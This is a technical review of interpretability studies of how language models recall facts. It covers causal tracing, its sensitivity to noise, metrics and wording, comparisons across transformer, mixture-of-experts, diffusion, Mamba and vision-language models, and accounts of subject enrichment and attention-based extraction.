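Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations for the large effect of restoring a window of layers together. The layers may do something jointly that none of them can do alone, such as raising the score of "Seattle" above those of its rivals, in which case the effect is real but belongs to the group. Or restoring the whole window may simply keep corrupted information from entering through those layers, which restoring a single layer cannot do. They recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are too small to see. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* still restored windows in its traces.

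Effects can also fail to add up for components other than neighbouring layers. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed pairs of components in GPT-2 small on tests of gender bias. The joint effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the sum of the separate effects. They also searched for groups of MLP neurons that matter for CounterFact facts in DistilGPT2, a compressed version of the same model. Scoring whole groups found sets with a larger effect than the same number of neurons chosen for their individual scores. Ranking components individually can therefore miss some that matter only in combination.

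### Noise or another landmark

Meng and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the kind of noise. They also corrupted the token after the subject, drew the noise from a uniform distribution, and matched it to the statistics of real embeddings. The general pattern remained, but the effects were smaller. With noise of only one standard deviation, the model's answers changed too little for tracing to work.

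All of these variants add random noise to the name. Zhang and Nanda compared this method with replacing the name with another real one. For example, the clean prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", to test which activations from the clean run change the answer from "Rome" back to "Paris". The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that each vector has a counterpart. They built 145 such pairs from the prompts that Meng and colleagues had released. GPT-2 XL predicted these facts fairly well, giving the correct answer an average probability of 49.0%.

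Restoring a window of five MLPs at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 when the subject was corrupted with noise, as in the original study. The peak was barely visible when the subject's name was swapped for another. It was two to five times higher with noise than with the swap, depending on the window size.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disturbs more than the model's information about the subject. No text produces embeddings like the noisy ones, so the model has never processed them, and its components may stop working normally. Their evidence comes from a different task in GPT-2 small, completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads copy the missing name to the end of the sentence. In the clean run, these heads placed an average of 58% of their attention on "Mary". With noise on the second "John",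 they placed 26% on "Mary" and 21% on "John". When the researchers replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads focused on one name as usual. Restoring the components that control where these heads attend recovered the original answer completely after the swap, but only about halfway after noise.

The gap may also have a less worrying cause. The Colosseum, like the Eiffel Tower, is a famous landmark in a European capital, so after a swap the restored activations need to supply only the difference between Paris and Rome. After noise, they may also have to supply the information that the subject is a landmark. Part of the taller peak after noise could come from this more general information, which helps the model answer the question but is not the fact itself.

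Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names instead of adding noise where possible, mainly because both prompts are then ordinary text. They do not call the results from noise illusory, and noise does not always exaggerate the peak. On simple addition and subtraction in GPT-J, swapping gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did.

The strength of the noise also matters. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied it in GPT-2 small and found that different components appeared important at different strengths. Even with a fixed type of corruption, the measured importance of a connection between components often varied across prompts by about half its average. None of their tasks involved recalling facts, so the figures may not carry over to CounterFact, but causal tracing relies on the same kind of calculation.

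*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three other popular methods of changing activations can also take a model outside its normal range, including some that changed its behaviour as intended. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that patching results include interactions that grow with the distance between the original activation and its replacement. Three standard deviations of noise is likely to make that distance large.

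### Probability or logit difference

The hypothesis also depends on how researchers measure recovery. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the correct object. A common alternative uses logits, the scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them to probabilities. For the Eiffel Tower, the logit difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome})$$

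Zhang and Nanda restored MLPs at every token of the prompt, five layers at a time, and compared the two measures. For each they added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last token of the name by the total at its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token of the name stands out under both kinds of corruption when the effect is measured by probability. When it is measured by logit difference, the last token is only slightly ahead after a swap, and the middle tokens matter more after noise. The claim that recall happens specifically at the last subject token is therefore weaker than it appears in the original plots.

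The two measures can disagree this much because equal changes in the logit difference can produce unequal changes in probability. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, an increase in the logit difference that takes "Paris" from 1% to 5% would take it from 50% to 84%. Measured by probability, activations that make an answer likely therefore show much larger effects than those that raise its logit but leave it unlikely.

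Measuring probability also hides components that suppress the correct answer. In Hase and colleagues' example, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" to 0.001. Restoring a component that suppresses "Seattle" could lower this by at most 0.001, too little to see on a plot, but the logit difference could still fall a lot.

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for these reasons, and *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses it with CounterFact. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", it compares the logit of "Virginia" with that of "Milan", the false object that CounterFact provides for editing. Like CounterFact's own scores, logit difference can favor "Virginia" over "Milan" even when "Virginia" is not the model's answer. For a claim about what brings the answer back, it makes sense to report both the logit difference and whether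 the model gives the correct answer.

### Facts that do not follow the average

The layer that works best on average over 1,000 facts may not be the best layer for many of them. When Meng and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each fact, restoring the vector at the last subject token raised the average probability of the correct answer to 19.5%, compared with 15.0% when they used the same layer for every fact. This gap suggests that the most effective layer varies between facts, although choosing the best of 48 results would raise the average a little by chance.

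Hase and colleagues examined this variation by tracing the same 652 facts they edited in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default, a choice based on averaged traces, and a related method edits several early layers. For many facts, the strongest tracing effect was in other layers, including 1 to 3 and 16 to 20.

The decisive token also varies. GPT-2 XL reads the name of the file system NTFS as several tokens, and the MLPs at the last letter were decisive for recalling that Microsoft developed it. For "Windows Media Player", also a Microsoft product, the decisive token was "Windows", and the information seemed to pass through attention at "Media". Similarly, recalling that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo did not depend on the word "Electric".

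These exceptions are perhaps weaker counterevidence than they seem. "Windows" is already the name of a Microsoft product, and other Mitsubishi companies also have their headquarters in Tokyo. The model may recognise the better-known entity at the first word and take the answer from there. Recall would then still happen at the last token of an entity's name, but that entity would not be the one in the triple. Alternatively, the model may be guessing from the name, and a trace alone would not distinguish the two explanations.

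### The same fact in other words

If a fact sits at one layer, its trace should peak there however someone phrases the question. In July 2026, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, described a program for exploring such questions and tried it on GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Layer found by tracing |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
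| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |
| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | 18 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | 14 |

The model completed them all correctly. Benz and colleagues conclude that tracing tends to point to the same region but may be unsuitable for picking out a single layer. They offer a few examples rather than a statistical test, and say the variation needs proper study.

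The prompts that gave layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". Each token in GPT-2 XL can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in the clean runs the MLPs do the same computation on the name in both prompts, and the name's vectors are identical at every layer. If both peaks lie within the name, the four-layer shift must come from how later words use those vectors or from chance differences in the noise. In either case, the layer that tracing finds does not depend only on how the model stores the fact.

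The later words can also contribute to the answer themselves. Benz and colleagues converted the intermediate vectors of the two Space Needle prompts into predicted tokens, and "Seattle" was already among the top ten at layers 3 and 2. They think the model was matching "downtown" with "Seattle". When they moved "downtown" to the front, in "In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of", the early "Seattle" disappeared, although the trace still gave layer 14. Causal tracing leaves "downtown" intact in both the clean and the corrupted run, so its contribution largely cancels out.

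Wording similarly affects studies of other tasks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that models tend to use different sets of components for prompts built from different templates, even when the task is the same. With CounterFact's paraphrase prompts, researchers could trace each fact in more than one wording and report the spread of layers along with the average.

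## Do other kinds of model show the same pattern?

Tracing brought answers back at two places in GPT-2 XL, which researchers often call the early site and the late site. The early site is the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers, and the late site is the last prompt token in the late layers. Almost any model should have the late site, so the early site is the better test of whether other models recall facts in the same way.

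Layer numbers aren't directly comparable between models. Layer 15 is about a third of the way through GPT-2 XL, but it is the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B. Raw changes in probability are also hard to compare, because some models assign higher probabilities to their answers than others before any corruption.

### Other models that predict the next token

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models from four families: GPT, Llama, Qwen2.5, and versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek fine-tuned on outputs from its R1 model. For each model, the paper used 100 CounterFact facts that the model completed correctly and focused on the last subject token.

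The first experiment used causal tracing with noise. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the early MLPs had a strong effect, as in the original study. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek's version of it, early attention had a strong effect too, mostly in a single layer near the start.

They then froze either attention or the MLP at its corrupted values during the restoration, as Meng and colleagues had done, and called this severing. They severed the layers where each component's effect was most concentrated:

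| Model | Effect lost by severing attention | Effect lost by severing the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

Severing the MLP did as much damage in Qwen as in Llama, which doesn't fit the idea that the Qwen models rely on attention instead of MLPs. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates attention, because information can reach the token by another path when one is blocked. That may be right, but it doesn't explain the MLP result.

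In their last experiment, knockout, they set the output of attention or the MLP to zero in five consecutive layers, then measured what share of the model's 50 top-ranked tokens were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Blocking early MLPs lowered this share substantially in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In the two Qwen-based models, blocking early attention also lowered it substantially. However, the measure covers any word related to the subject, not just the correct object, so it would also fall if the model had failed to recognise the name. Five layers are also nearly a third of Llama-3.2-1B but about a tenth of GPT-2 XL, so the same knockout is a much larger intervention in the smaller model.

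Choe and colleagues tested whether tokenisation could explain the role of early attention, since attention has to bring the tokens of a multi-token name together at the last one. They repeated the tracing with 100 single-token subjects, and the Qwen-based models still showed stronger effects in early attention than the GPT models did. They also compared MLP size, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary size, but none of these separated the two groups. Llama and Qwen, for example, use the same type of attention.

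The results don't divide consistently by model family either. GPT-2 Large showed a strong contribution from early attention. Llama-3.2-3B lost more in the knockout when its early attention was blocked, although tracing had found no clear effect there. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave inconsistent results.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* includes a separate trace of Qwen2.5-7B. It also found an early contribution from attention, but the MLPs had the larger effect. This study used a different set of facts, restored ten layers at a time, and measured the share of lost probability that restoration recovered. Together, the two studies are good evidence that Qwen models use early attention more than GPT-2 XL does, but much weaker evidence that attention replaces the MLPs.

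The token with the strongest effect seems to vary less between models than the component does. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced knowledge of general rules, expressed as formulas, descriptions and instances. The last subject token had the strongest effect in GPT-J, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The depth at which the effect peaked depended on the form of the rule. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it peaked at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and at layers 13 to 15 for instances. A difference in depth between two models could therefore come from the prompts used in each study.

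### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace the single MLP in a layer with a set of smaller networks called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts and activates only a few. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, give the example of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 8 of 128 experts in each layer. The output of the layer's expert block is a weighted sum,

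$$v = \sum_{n \in S} g_n E_n(u)$$

where $u$ is the token's vector, $S$ is the set of active experts, $E_n(u)$ is the output of expert $n$, and $g_n$ is the weight the router gives it. Each expert can be read as a key-value memory of its own, so one expert could in principle hold a fact. Restoring the whole sum would not reveal this, because it restores every active expert at once.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (June 2026) examines experts individually. The researchers collected 256 CounterFact facts for Qwen3-30B-A3B and another 256 for Mixtral-8x7B, which activates 2 of its 8 experts. They corrupted the subject with noise, used half of the facts to choose a layer and an expert, and tested those choices on the other half.

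In Qwen3, restoring the expert block in the chosen layer, 44 of 48, raised the logit of the true object relative to the false one by an average of 0.90. Restoring the contribution of expert 69 alone raised it by 0.46, about half as much. Restoring other active experts in the same layer raised it far less on average.

Expert 69 was active for 116 of the 128 test facts, though, so it is not a dedicated store for any one fact. Its contribution does depend on the fact, since the benefit disappeared when the researchers inserted its contribution from a different fact. It also helped more with some relations than others, with an average gain of 0.83 for citizenship and 0.02 for genre, although each average covers fewer than ten facts. Restoring this expert alone never made the true object the model's top prediction.

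Mixtral gave a different result. At layer 19 of 32, the chosen expert did worse than the other active expert, but the pair the router selected did better than random pairs by an average of 0.30. The useful contribution at that layer seems to come from the two experts together.

These interventions were all at the final token of the prompt, so they concern the late site and don't show whether a mixture-of-experts model has an early site at the last subject token. The difference in depth between the two models, roughly nine-tenths of the way through Qwen3 and six-tenths through Mixtral, is hard to interpret because the study's filters left different facts for each model. The exact layer in Mixtral means little, since layer 21 did slightly better than layer 19 on the test facts.

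The early site is also harder to identify in these models because, as Gu and colleagues point out, a change in one layer alters the input to later routers, which may then activate different experts. Restoring a clean vector at "le" could bring back "Seattle" partly because later routers select the right experts again, even if the vector contains nothing about the city.

### Masked diffusion models

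A masked diffusion model starts with a row of mask tokens where the answer should go and predicts all of them at once, rather than writing from left to right. It then fills in some of them, typically those it predicts with the highest probability, and repeats the process until no masks are left. Every token can use information from every other token, including later ones.

A diffusion model is a useful test of why the last subject token matters. In GPT-2 XL, "le" is the first token at which the whole name "Space Needle" is available. In a diffusion model, the vector at "Space" can already include information from the rest of the name, so there is less reason for the last token to be special.

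*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares two diffusion models with left-to-right models of similar size and the same number of layers. LLaDA-8B is paired with Llama-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs. The site was weaker in the diffusion models. To check that this was not just lower confidence, the researchers grouped facts by the probability of the right answer before corruption. Some of their groups are below, with the share of the lost probability that came back at the early site:

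| Probability before corruption | Llama-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 78% | 14% | 77% | 35% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 59% | 23% | 74% | 45% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

The diffusion model was lower in every group, including those not shown. Each model had its own set of correctly answered facts, so differences between these sets could explain some of the gap. The gap more likely arises because recall in diffusion models is spread over more tokens and layers, as the researchers propose.

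LLaDA is better evidence than Dream that other kinds of model share the early site, because its developers trained it from scratch. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5 and may have kept Qwen's way of recalling facts. The LLaDA result also doesn't depend on noise. When the researchers set the MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero, ten layers at a time, the most damage came from nearly the same layers that tracing had identified.

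They later traced six more models, and five had their strongest effect at the last subject token. DiffuGPT-m, a small diffusion model adapted from GPT-2 medium, instead peaked at the first subject token.

### Mamba

Mamba has neither attention nor separate MLPs. Each layer carries information from token to token in a running state, and a gate controls how much of it passes into the layer's output. Sen Sharma and colleagues traced facts in Mamba-2.8b and in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They swapped one name for another, such as Michael Jordan for Pelé, instead of adding noise, so noise can't explain the results.

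Mamba had both an early and a late site. Up to about layer 46 of 64, the effect was strong at the last subject token and almost absent at the end of the prompt. After that, it moved to the end of the prompt, more sharply than in Pythia.

In Pythia, a transformer, MLP outputs had an effect at the early site but not at the late one. No part of a Mamba layer showed this pattern. The running state had an effect only at the late site, much like attention, and the layer's combined output had an effect at both. The gate had a stronger effect at the early site, but its effects were very weak. A model can therefore have an early site without a component that has an effect only there, so an early site alone is poor evidence that facts are stored in MLPs.

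Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that processing text from left to right produces the early site, whatever the architecture, because the model can identify a name only once it reaches the end of it. The weaker early sites in the diffusion models partly support this. But LLaDA has an early site even though it doesn't process text from left to right, so processing order can't be the whole explanation.

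Filtering is less of a problem in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), where Endy, Grosbard and colleagues compared GPT-2 with three Mamba-type models on the same 672 CounterFact facts, all of which every model completed correctly. They blocked information flow from chosen tokens to the final one, nine layers at a time, and plotted the results by relative depth. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the right answer in all the models, and the drop came at a similar relative depth, somewhat past the middle.

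Blocking the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", hurt GPT-2 most in the earliest layers and the Mamba models only in later ones. The models were given the same questions, so a difference in facts can't explain the different pattern. Llama 3 and Mistral, two other transformers, behaved like GPT-2. The nine-layer block did much more harm to the smallest models, where it covered 37.5% of the layers.

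In Mamba-1, stopping the final token from using its own earlier information in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, even for facts where it had been low. Endy and colleagues have no explanation for this. Blocking a path evidently does more than remove the information that travels along it, which is a reason for caution in interpreting this kind of experiment.

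### When the entity arrives as a picture

All of these experiments change a model's activations, and the change itself might produce the effect. Models that accept images can be tested without changing their activations. If early MLPs supply facts about an entity, a model should be worse at recalling those facts when it identifies the entity from an image only after those layers.

*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) examines this in vision-language models. Many of these models combine an image encoder with an existing text model, called the backbone. A small adapter turns the encoder's output into vectors that the backbone can process like tokens. One example in the paper pairs a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier with a question about its country. The model may not identify the glacier from the photograph until the middle layers, after the early MLPs have run,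 whereas a written name enters at the first layer, so every MLP can respond to it.

They asked 14 models 1,000 questions each and counted only questions where the model could name the entity in the picture. Eleven models did worse with the picture than the text model did with the name. Some of the gaps are small enough to be chance, but others are large. For five models they also looked for the early site, using a method that estimates the effect of patching each component from gradients:

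| Model | Correct from the name | Correct from the picture | Early site with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | No |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | No |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | No |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | Yes |

With text, all the backbones had the early site. With pictures, the three LLaVA models had only the late one.

Venhoff and colleagues also trained probes at each layer to identify the entity, using 50 kinds of object from ImageNet. The probes did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models, but did well from the start in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3. They used the vectors of the question's tokens, not the image's, so they show when the entity's identity had reached the question's tokens. A LLaVA model might recognise the object earlier in the image tokens and pass that information on late.

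The models failed in the way that the early-MLP account predicts, even though nobody added noise or replaced a vector. Their accuracy figures are also evidence about whether early MLPs are necessary in ordinary use, which tracing can't provide by restoring a clean vector.

The models in this comparison also differ in other ways. Qwen2.5-VL had far more training on images than the LLaVA models, and Gemma-3 was trained on images and text together from the beginning. The LLaVA models' scores were compared with those of their original backbones, but training on images had changed the backbones' weights within the LLaVA models and may have erased some of the missing facts.

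To test the cause more directly, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions that each LLaVA model got wrong and its backbone got right. They copied the backbone's early MLP outputs for the entity's name into the LLaVA model. On average, this corrected 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at random positions. The 35% is probably somewhat high, because they reported the best range of layers and chose the insertion position by how far it moved the model towards the backbone's answer. The copied outputs may also have contained the answer. Even so, the early MLP outputs seem to be part of what the LLaVA models were missing.

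A simpler remedy is to have the model describe the picture and name the entity before it answers, so that the name passes through the early layers as text. This raised the score of Pixtral-12B, another model built with an adapter, from 36% to 48%, while its text backbone rose only from 41% to 45% with similar prompting. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 28% to 37%, which suggests that it still had some of the facts it had failed to recall from pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not improve, partly because the longer prompt often made its answers less structured.

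## How does information about an entity build up and reach the answer?

Causal tracing can show that a clean vector at the last token of "Space Needle" brings back "Seattle", but it says little about what that vector contains or how the answer gets from there to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the flow of information instead and proposed an account in three steps. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", it runs as follows:

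1. In the early and middle layers, MLPs add many attributes of the company to the vector at the last token of its name. This is subject enrichment.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, ownership, to the final token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the final token read the company's vector and extract the attribute that fits the relation, "Apple".

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28. For each model, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

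### Blocking attention between tokens

Only attention moves information from one token to another in these models, so cutting it at chosen places shows which transfers the answer depends on. Geva and colleagues call this attention knockout. In each head, the weight that token $r$ gives to an earlier token $c$ is

$$A_{rc} = \mathrm{softmax}_c\left(\frac{q_r \cdot k_c}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{rc}\right)$$

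Here $q_r$ is a query vector computed from token $r$, $k_c$ is a key vector computed from token $c$, $d$ is the length of both, and $M_{rc}$ is normally zero. Setting $M_{rc}$ to minus infinity makes the attention weight zero, so token $r$ receives nothing directly from token $c$ in that layer. Information could still cross in a neighbouring layer, so the researchers blocked this connection in nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

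Blocking the prompt's final token from attending to the subject cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the strongest effect in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, cut the probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. The final token therefore seems to receive the relation first and the subject second. The subject's last token mattered most. The prediction usually stayed the same when the final token could attend to that token but to no other part of the subject.

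Part of the drop caused by blocking attention is unrelated to the fact. Both models depend on attention to the first token of a prompt, whatever that token is, and in many CounterFact prompts it belongs to the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first token unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. In GPT-J, between layers 5 and 20, the effect of blocking the relation fell from about 20% to under 5%. The two peaks remained in the same order, but the original percentages are too high.

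Popovič and Färber (2026) found further evidence that information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, they trained probes on what each attention head adds at the token just before the object. In four Llama and Qwen models, the probes picked the right relation from five options about 90% of the time. Accuracy was about 65% when the probes had only what the heads took from the subject's last token, so much of the information must come from other words.

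### What the subject's vector contains

To see what had built up at the subject, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. It takes a vector from the middle of the network and converts it to word probabilities as if it had come from the last layer:

$$p_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(E\,h_i^{(l)}\right)$$

The model uses the matrix $E$ to turn its final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" include "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the list at layer 25 is mostly words like "Jr", "Sr" and "era", but by layer 35 it includes "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers".

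They quantified these impressions with the attributes rate. For each subject, they collected the words from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention it, then removed common words and short fragments, which left about 1,150 tokens per subject for GPT-2 XL. The attributes rate is the share of the vector's 50 top-ranked tokens that appear in this set. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other tokens. The average of the name's token embeddings scored 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the related words must come from processing inside the network.

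Geva and colleagues then set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. Removing early MLP outputs lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. This is the main evidence that MLPs enrich the subject's representation.

The attributes rate, like the similar measure that Choe and colleagues used, counts related words as well as the correct answer. "Hockey" and "NHL" would raise it even if the model represented only that Messier plays hockey, so a high rate is stronger evidence that the model has identified the right kind of entity than that it has retrieved any particular fact. The logit lens is also unreliable in early layers, where vectors may hold information in a form that the final matrix cannot decode.

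### How attention extracts the attribute

The logit lens also works on the output of a single layer's attention at the final token. Geva and colleagues count an extraction event when the top token of that output matches the model's prediction. At least one attention layer extracted the answer in 68.2% of prompts for GPT-2 XL and 76.7% for GPT-J. MLPs at the final token did so in 31.3% and 41% of prompts, respectively. When the final token could not attend to the subject, attention extracted the answer in only 30.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts. Blocking attention to the other tokens had a similar effect.

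Extraction also depends on enrichment. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers subject vectors from much earlier in the network, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

When GPT-2 XL extracted an answer (for example, "Apple" for Beats Music), the answer's average rank in the subject's vector was 999.5 out of about 50,000 tokens. A few very poor ranks could inflate that average, but the heads clearly do more than copy the top-ranked token.

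Some attention heads appear to store associations between subjects and answers, so MLPs may not be the only place where the model stores facts. Multiplying a head's weight matrices by the vocabulary matrix shows which output words it favours for each input word. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. Seven heads in GPT-2 XL each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the prompts, and their weights contain hundreds of pairs, such as "Helsinki" with "Finnish" and "Chicago" with "Illinois". One of these heads also pairs "Hiro" with "Japanese" and "oglu" with "Turkish", which would help a model guess a nationality from a name it had never seen.

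### From several tokens to one entity

The model must treat "Space", "Need" and "le" as one name before any of this can start. Feucht and colleagues found a possible trace of that process in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. They trained linear probes on ordinary text to recover, from a token's vector, the token itself, the three before it and the one after it. They then tested the probes on the CounterFact and Wikidata prompts that the models completed correctly.

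At the last token of CounterFact subjects, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for the preceding tokens and for the current one, even though attention has to bring information about the preceding tokens together there. Earlier tokens in the same names did not show this pattern. In "Star Wars", for example, a probe on "Wars" soon can no longer reliably identify "Star" or even "Wars". Feucht and colleagues call this effect token erasure and suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens as it forms a representation of the whole name.

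Erasure also occurred with named entities in Wikipedia articles and with ordinary words. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which has a useful meaning alone, so it needs some way to recognise the whole sequence. But the word has no attributes, such as a maker or headquarters, for the model to recall. Erasure is therefore better evidence that the model has combined the tokens than that it has retrieved facts about what they name.

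A linear probe trained on other text may fail to recover an entity's tokens even if the information survives in another form, so its failure isn't conclusive evidence of erasure. Feucht and colleagues tested only entities the models had facts about, so their results don't show whether the tokens of an invented name would be erased too. They also did not test whether preventing the erasure would impair recall.

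Erasure was a poor way to find names. Feucht and colleagues scored sequences of tokens by how far the probes' confidence fell between layers 1 and 9, with a penalty if confidence also fell for tokens outside the sequence. Across 500 Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences this method found in Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or named entities, and it missed most of the ones in the text. In Llama-3-8b, about 5% of the sequences it found were multi-token words or named entities. That model's vocabulary is four times as large, and many of its high-scoring sequences were longer phrases such as "by per capita income".

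### The search for a lookup table

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, tried to explain enrichment neuron by neuron. They studied only how Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 32 layers, recalls which sport an athlete plays. Many people share a first name or a surname, so the model usually needs both to identify the athlete. They selected 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players from Wikidata for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They began each prompt with the fact that Tiger Woods plays golf and then asked about one of the athletes.

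The Google DeepMind team divided the process into three stages, close to those of Geva and colleagues. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the tokens of the name at its last token. MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the combined tokens into a vector from which a linear map can read the sport. Attention heads, above all one in layer 16, then carry the sport to the end of the prompt. The team checked this by replacing more and more of the model with simpler parts:

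| Version of the model | Correct sport |
|---|---|
| Full model, on athletes chosen because it got them right | 100% |
| Everything from layer 16 onwards replaced by a linear map built from one head's weights | 98% |
| The same map applied at layer 6 | About 90% |
| Also without the rest of the prompt, and without attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% at layer 6, up to 94% with more layers |

Guessing at random among three sports would give 33%. The last row is strong evidence for enrichment, at least for this relation, because the model made the sport readable from the name alone, without being asked about it. The sample may include some lucky guesses, since a random guess would be right a third of the time. The 50% threshold reduces this problem but may not remove it.

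That left five MLP layers to explain. Nanda and colleagues rejected the simplest hypothesis, that some neurons respond only when "Michael" and "Jordan" occur together and directly output everything the model has stored about Michael Jordan. If this were true, the same neurons should matter for every fact about him. But when the researchers altered neurons one at a time, they found little correlation between those that mattered for different facts. The MLP layers also depended on one another's outputs, so the lookup could not be a single step.

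Under their second hypothesis, which resembled hashing in computer science, the first few MLPs would turn each name into an almost arbitrary code, and later ones would look up the sport for that code. This would keep the model from concluding that anyone called Michael Duncan plays basketball because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan did. As the hypothesis predicts, names such as "Michael Smith" and "John Jordan" could not account for a large part of the vector for "Michael Jordan". But a purely arbitrary code would contain no information about the sport, and probes became steadily better at reading the sport through the supposed hashing layers. MLPs 1 and 2 also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, although hashing should treat them alike. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the strong version of the hypothesis was false and that a weaker version was hard to prove or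 disprove.

A neuron in layer 5 responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. It also responded to other text about sport, and partly amplified a baseball signal that was already there.

They think the neuron-level account may have failed because of the task itself. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help with learning that George Brett plays baseball. A network that has to memorise such pairs separately has no general rule to learn and is unlikely to form meaningful intermediate steps. They also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, and these were no easier to interpret. They recommend treating early MLPs as a lookup table and studying its output. In a later comment, Nanda called the results fairly negative.

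This explanation is plausible, but there may be structure that Nanda and colleagues didn't find. They tested a few specific hypotheses on one relation, and they describe the range of possible hypotheses as large.

### An answer made of several contributions

The sport heads also extracted an athlete's sport even when the prompt asked about something else, which the three-step account doesn't predict. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, investigated this in the same model with 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. They applied the logit lens to each attention head's output and split that output by source token. The residual stream is a sum, so the answer's logit is roughly the sum of the components' contributions.

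They found four kinds of contribution at the final token. Subject heads extract attributes of the subject, largely regardless of the question. Relation heads use the words of the relation to extract a range of possible answers, such as many different countries. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs also raise the scores of many answers of the type the relation calls for, without favouring the correct one.

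Here is how such contributions could produce an answer to "The Colosseum is in the country of". The logits are invented:

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Mixed heads | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| MLPs | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 4 | 6 |

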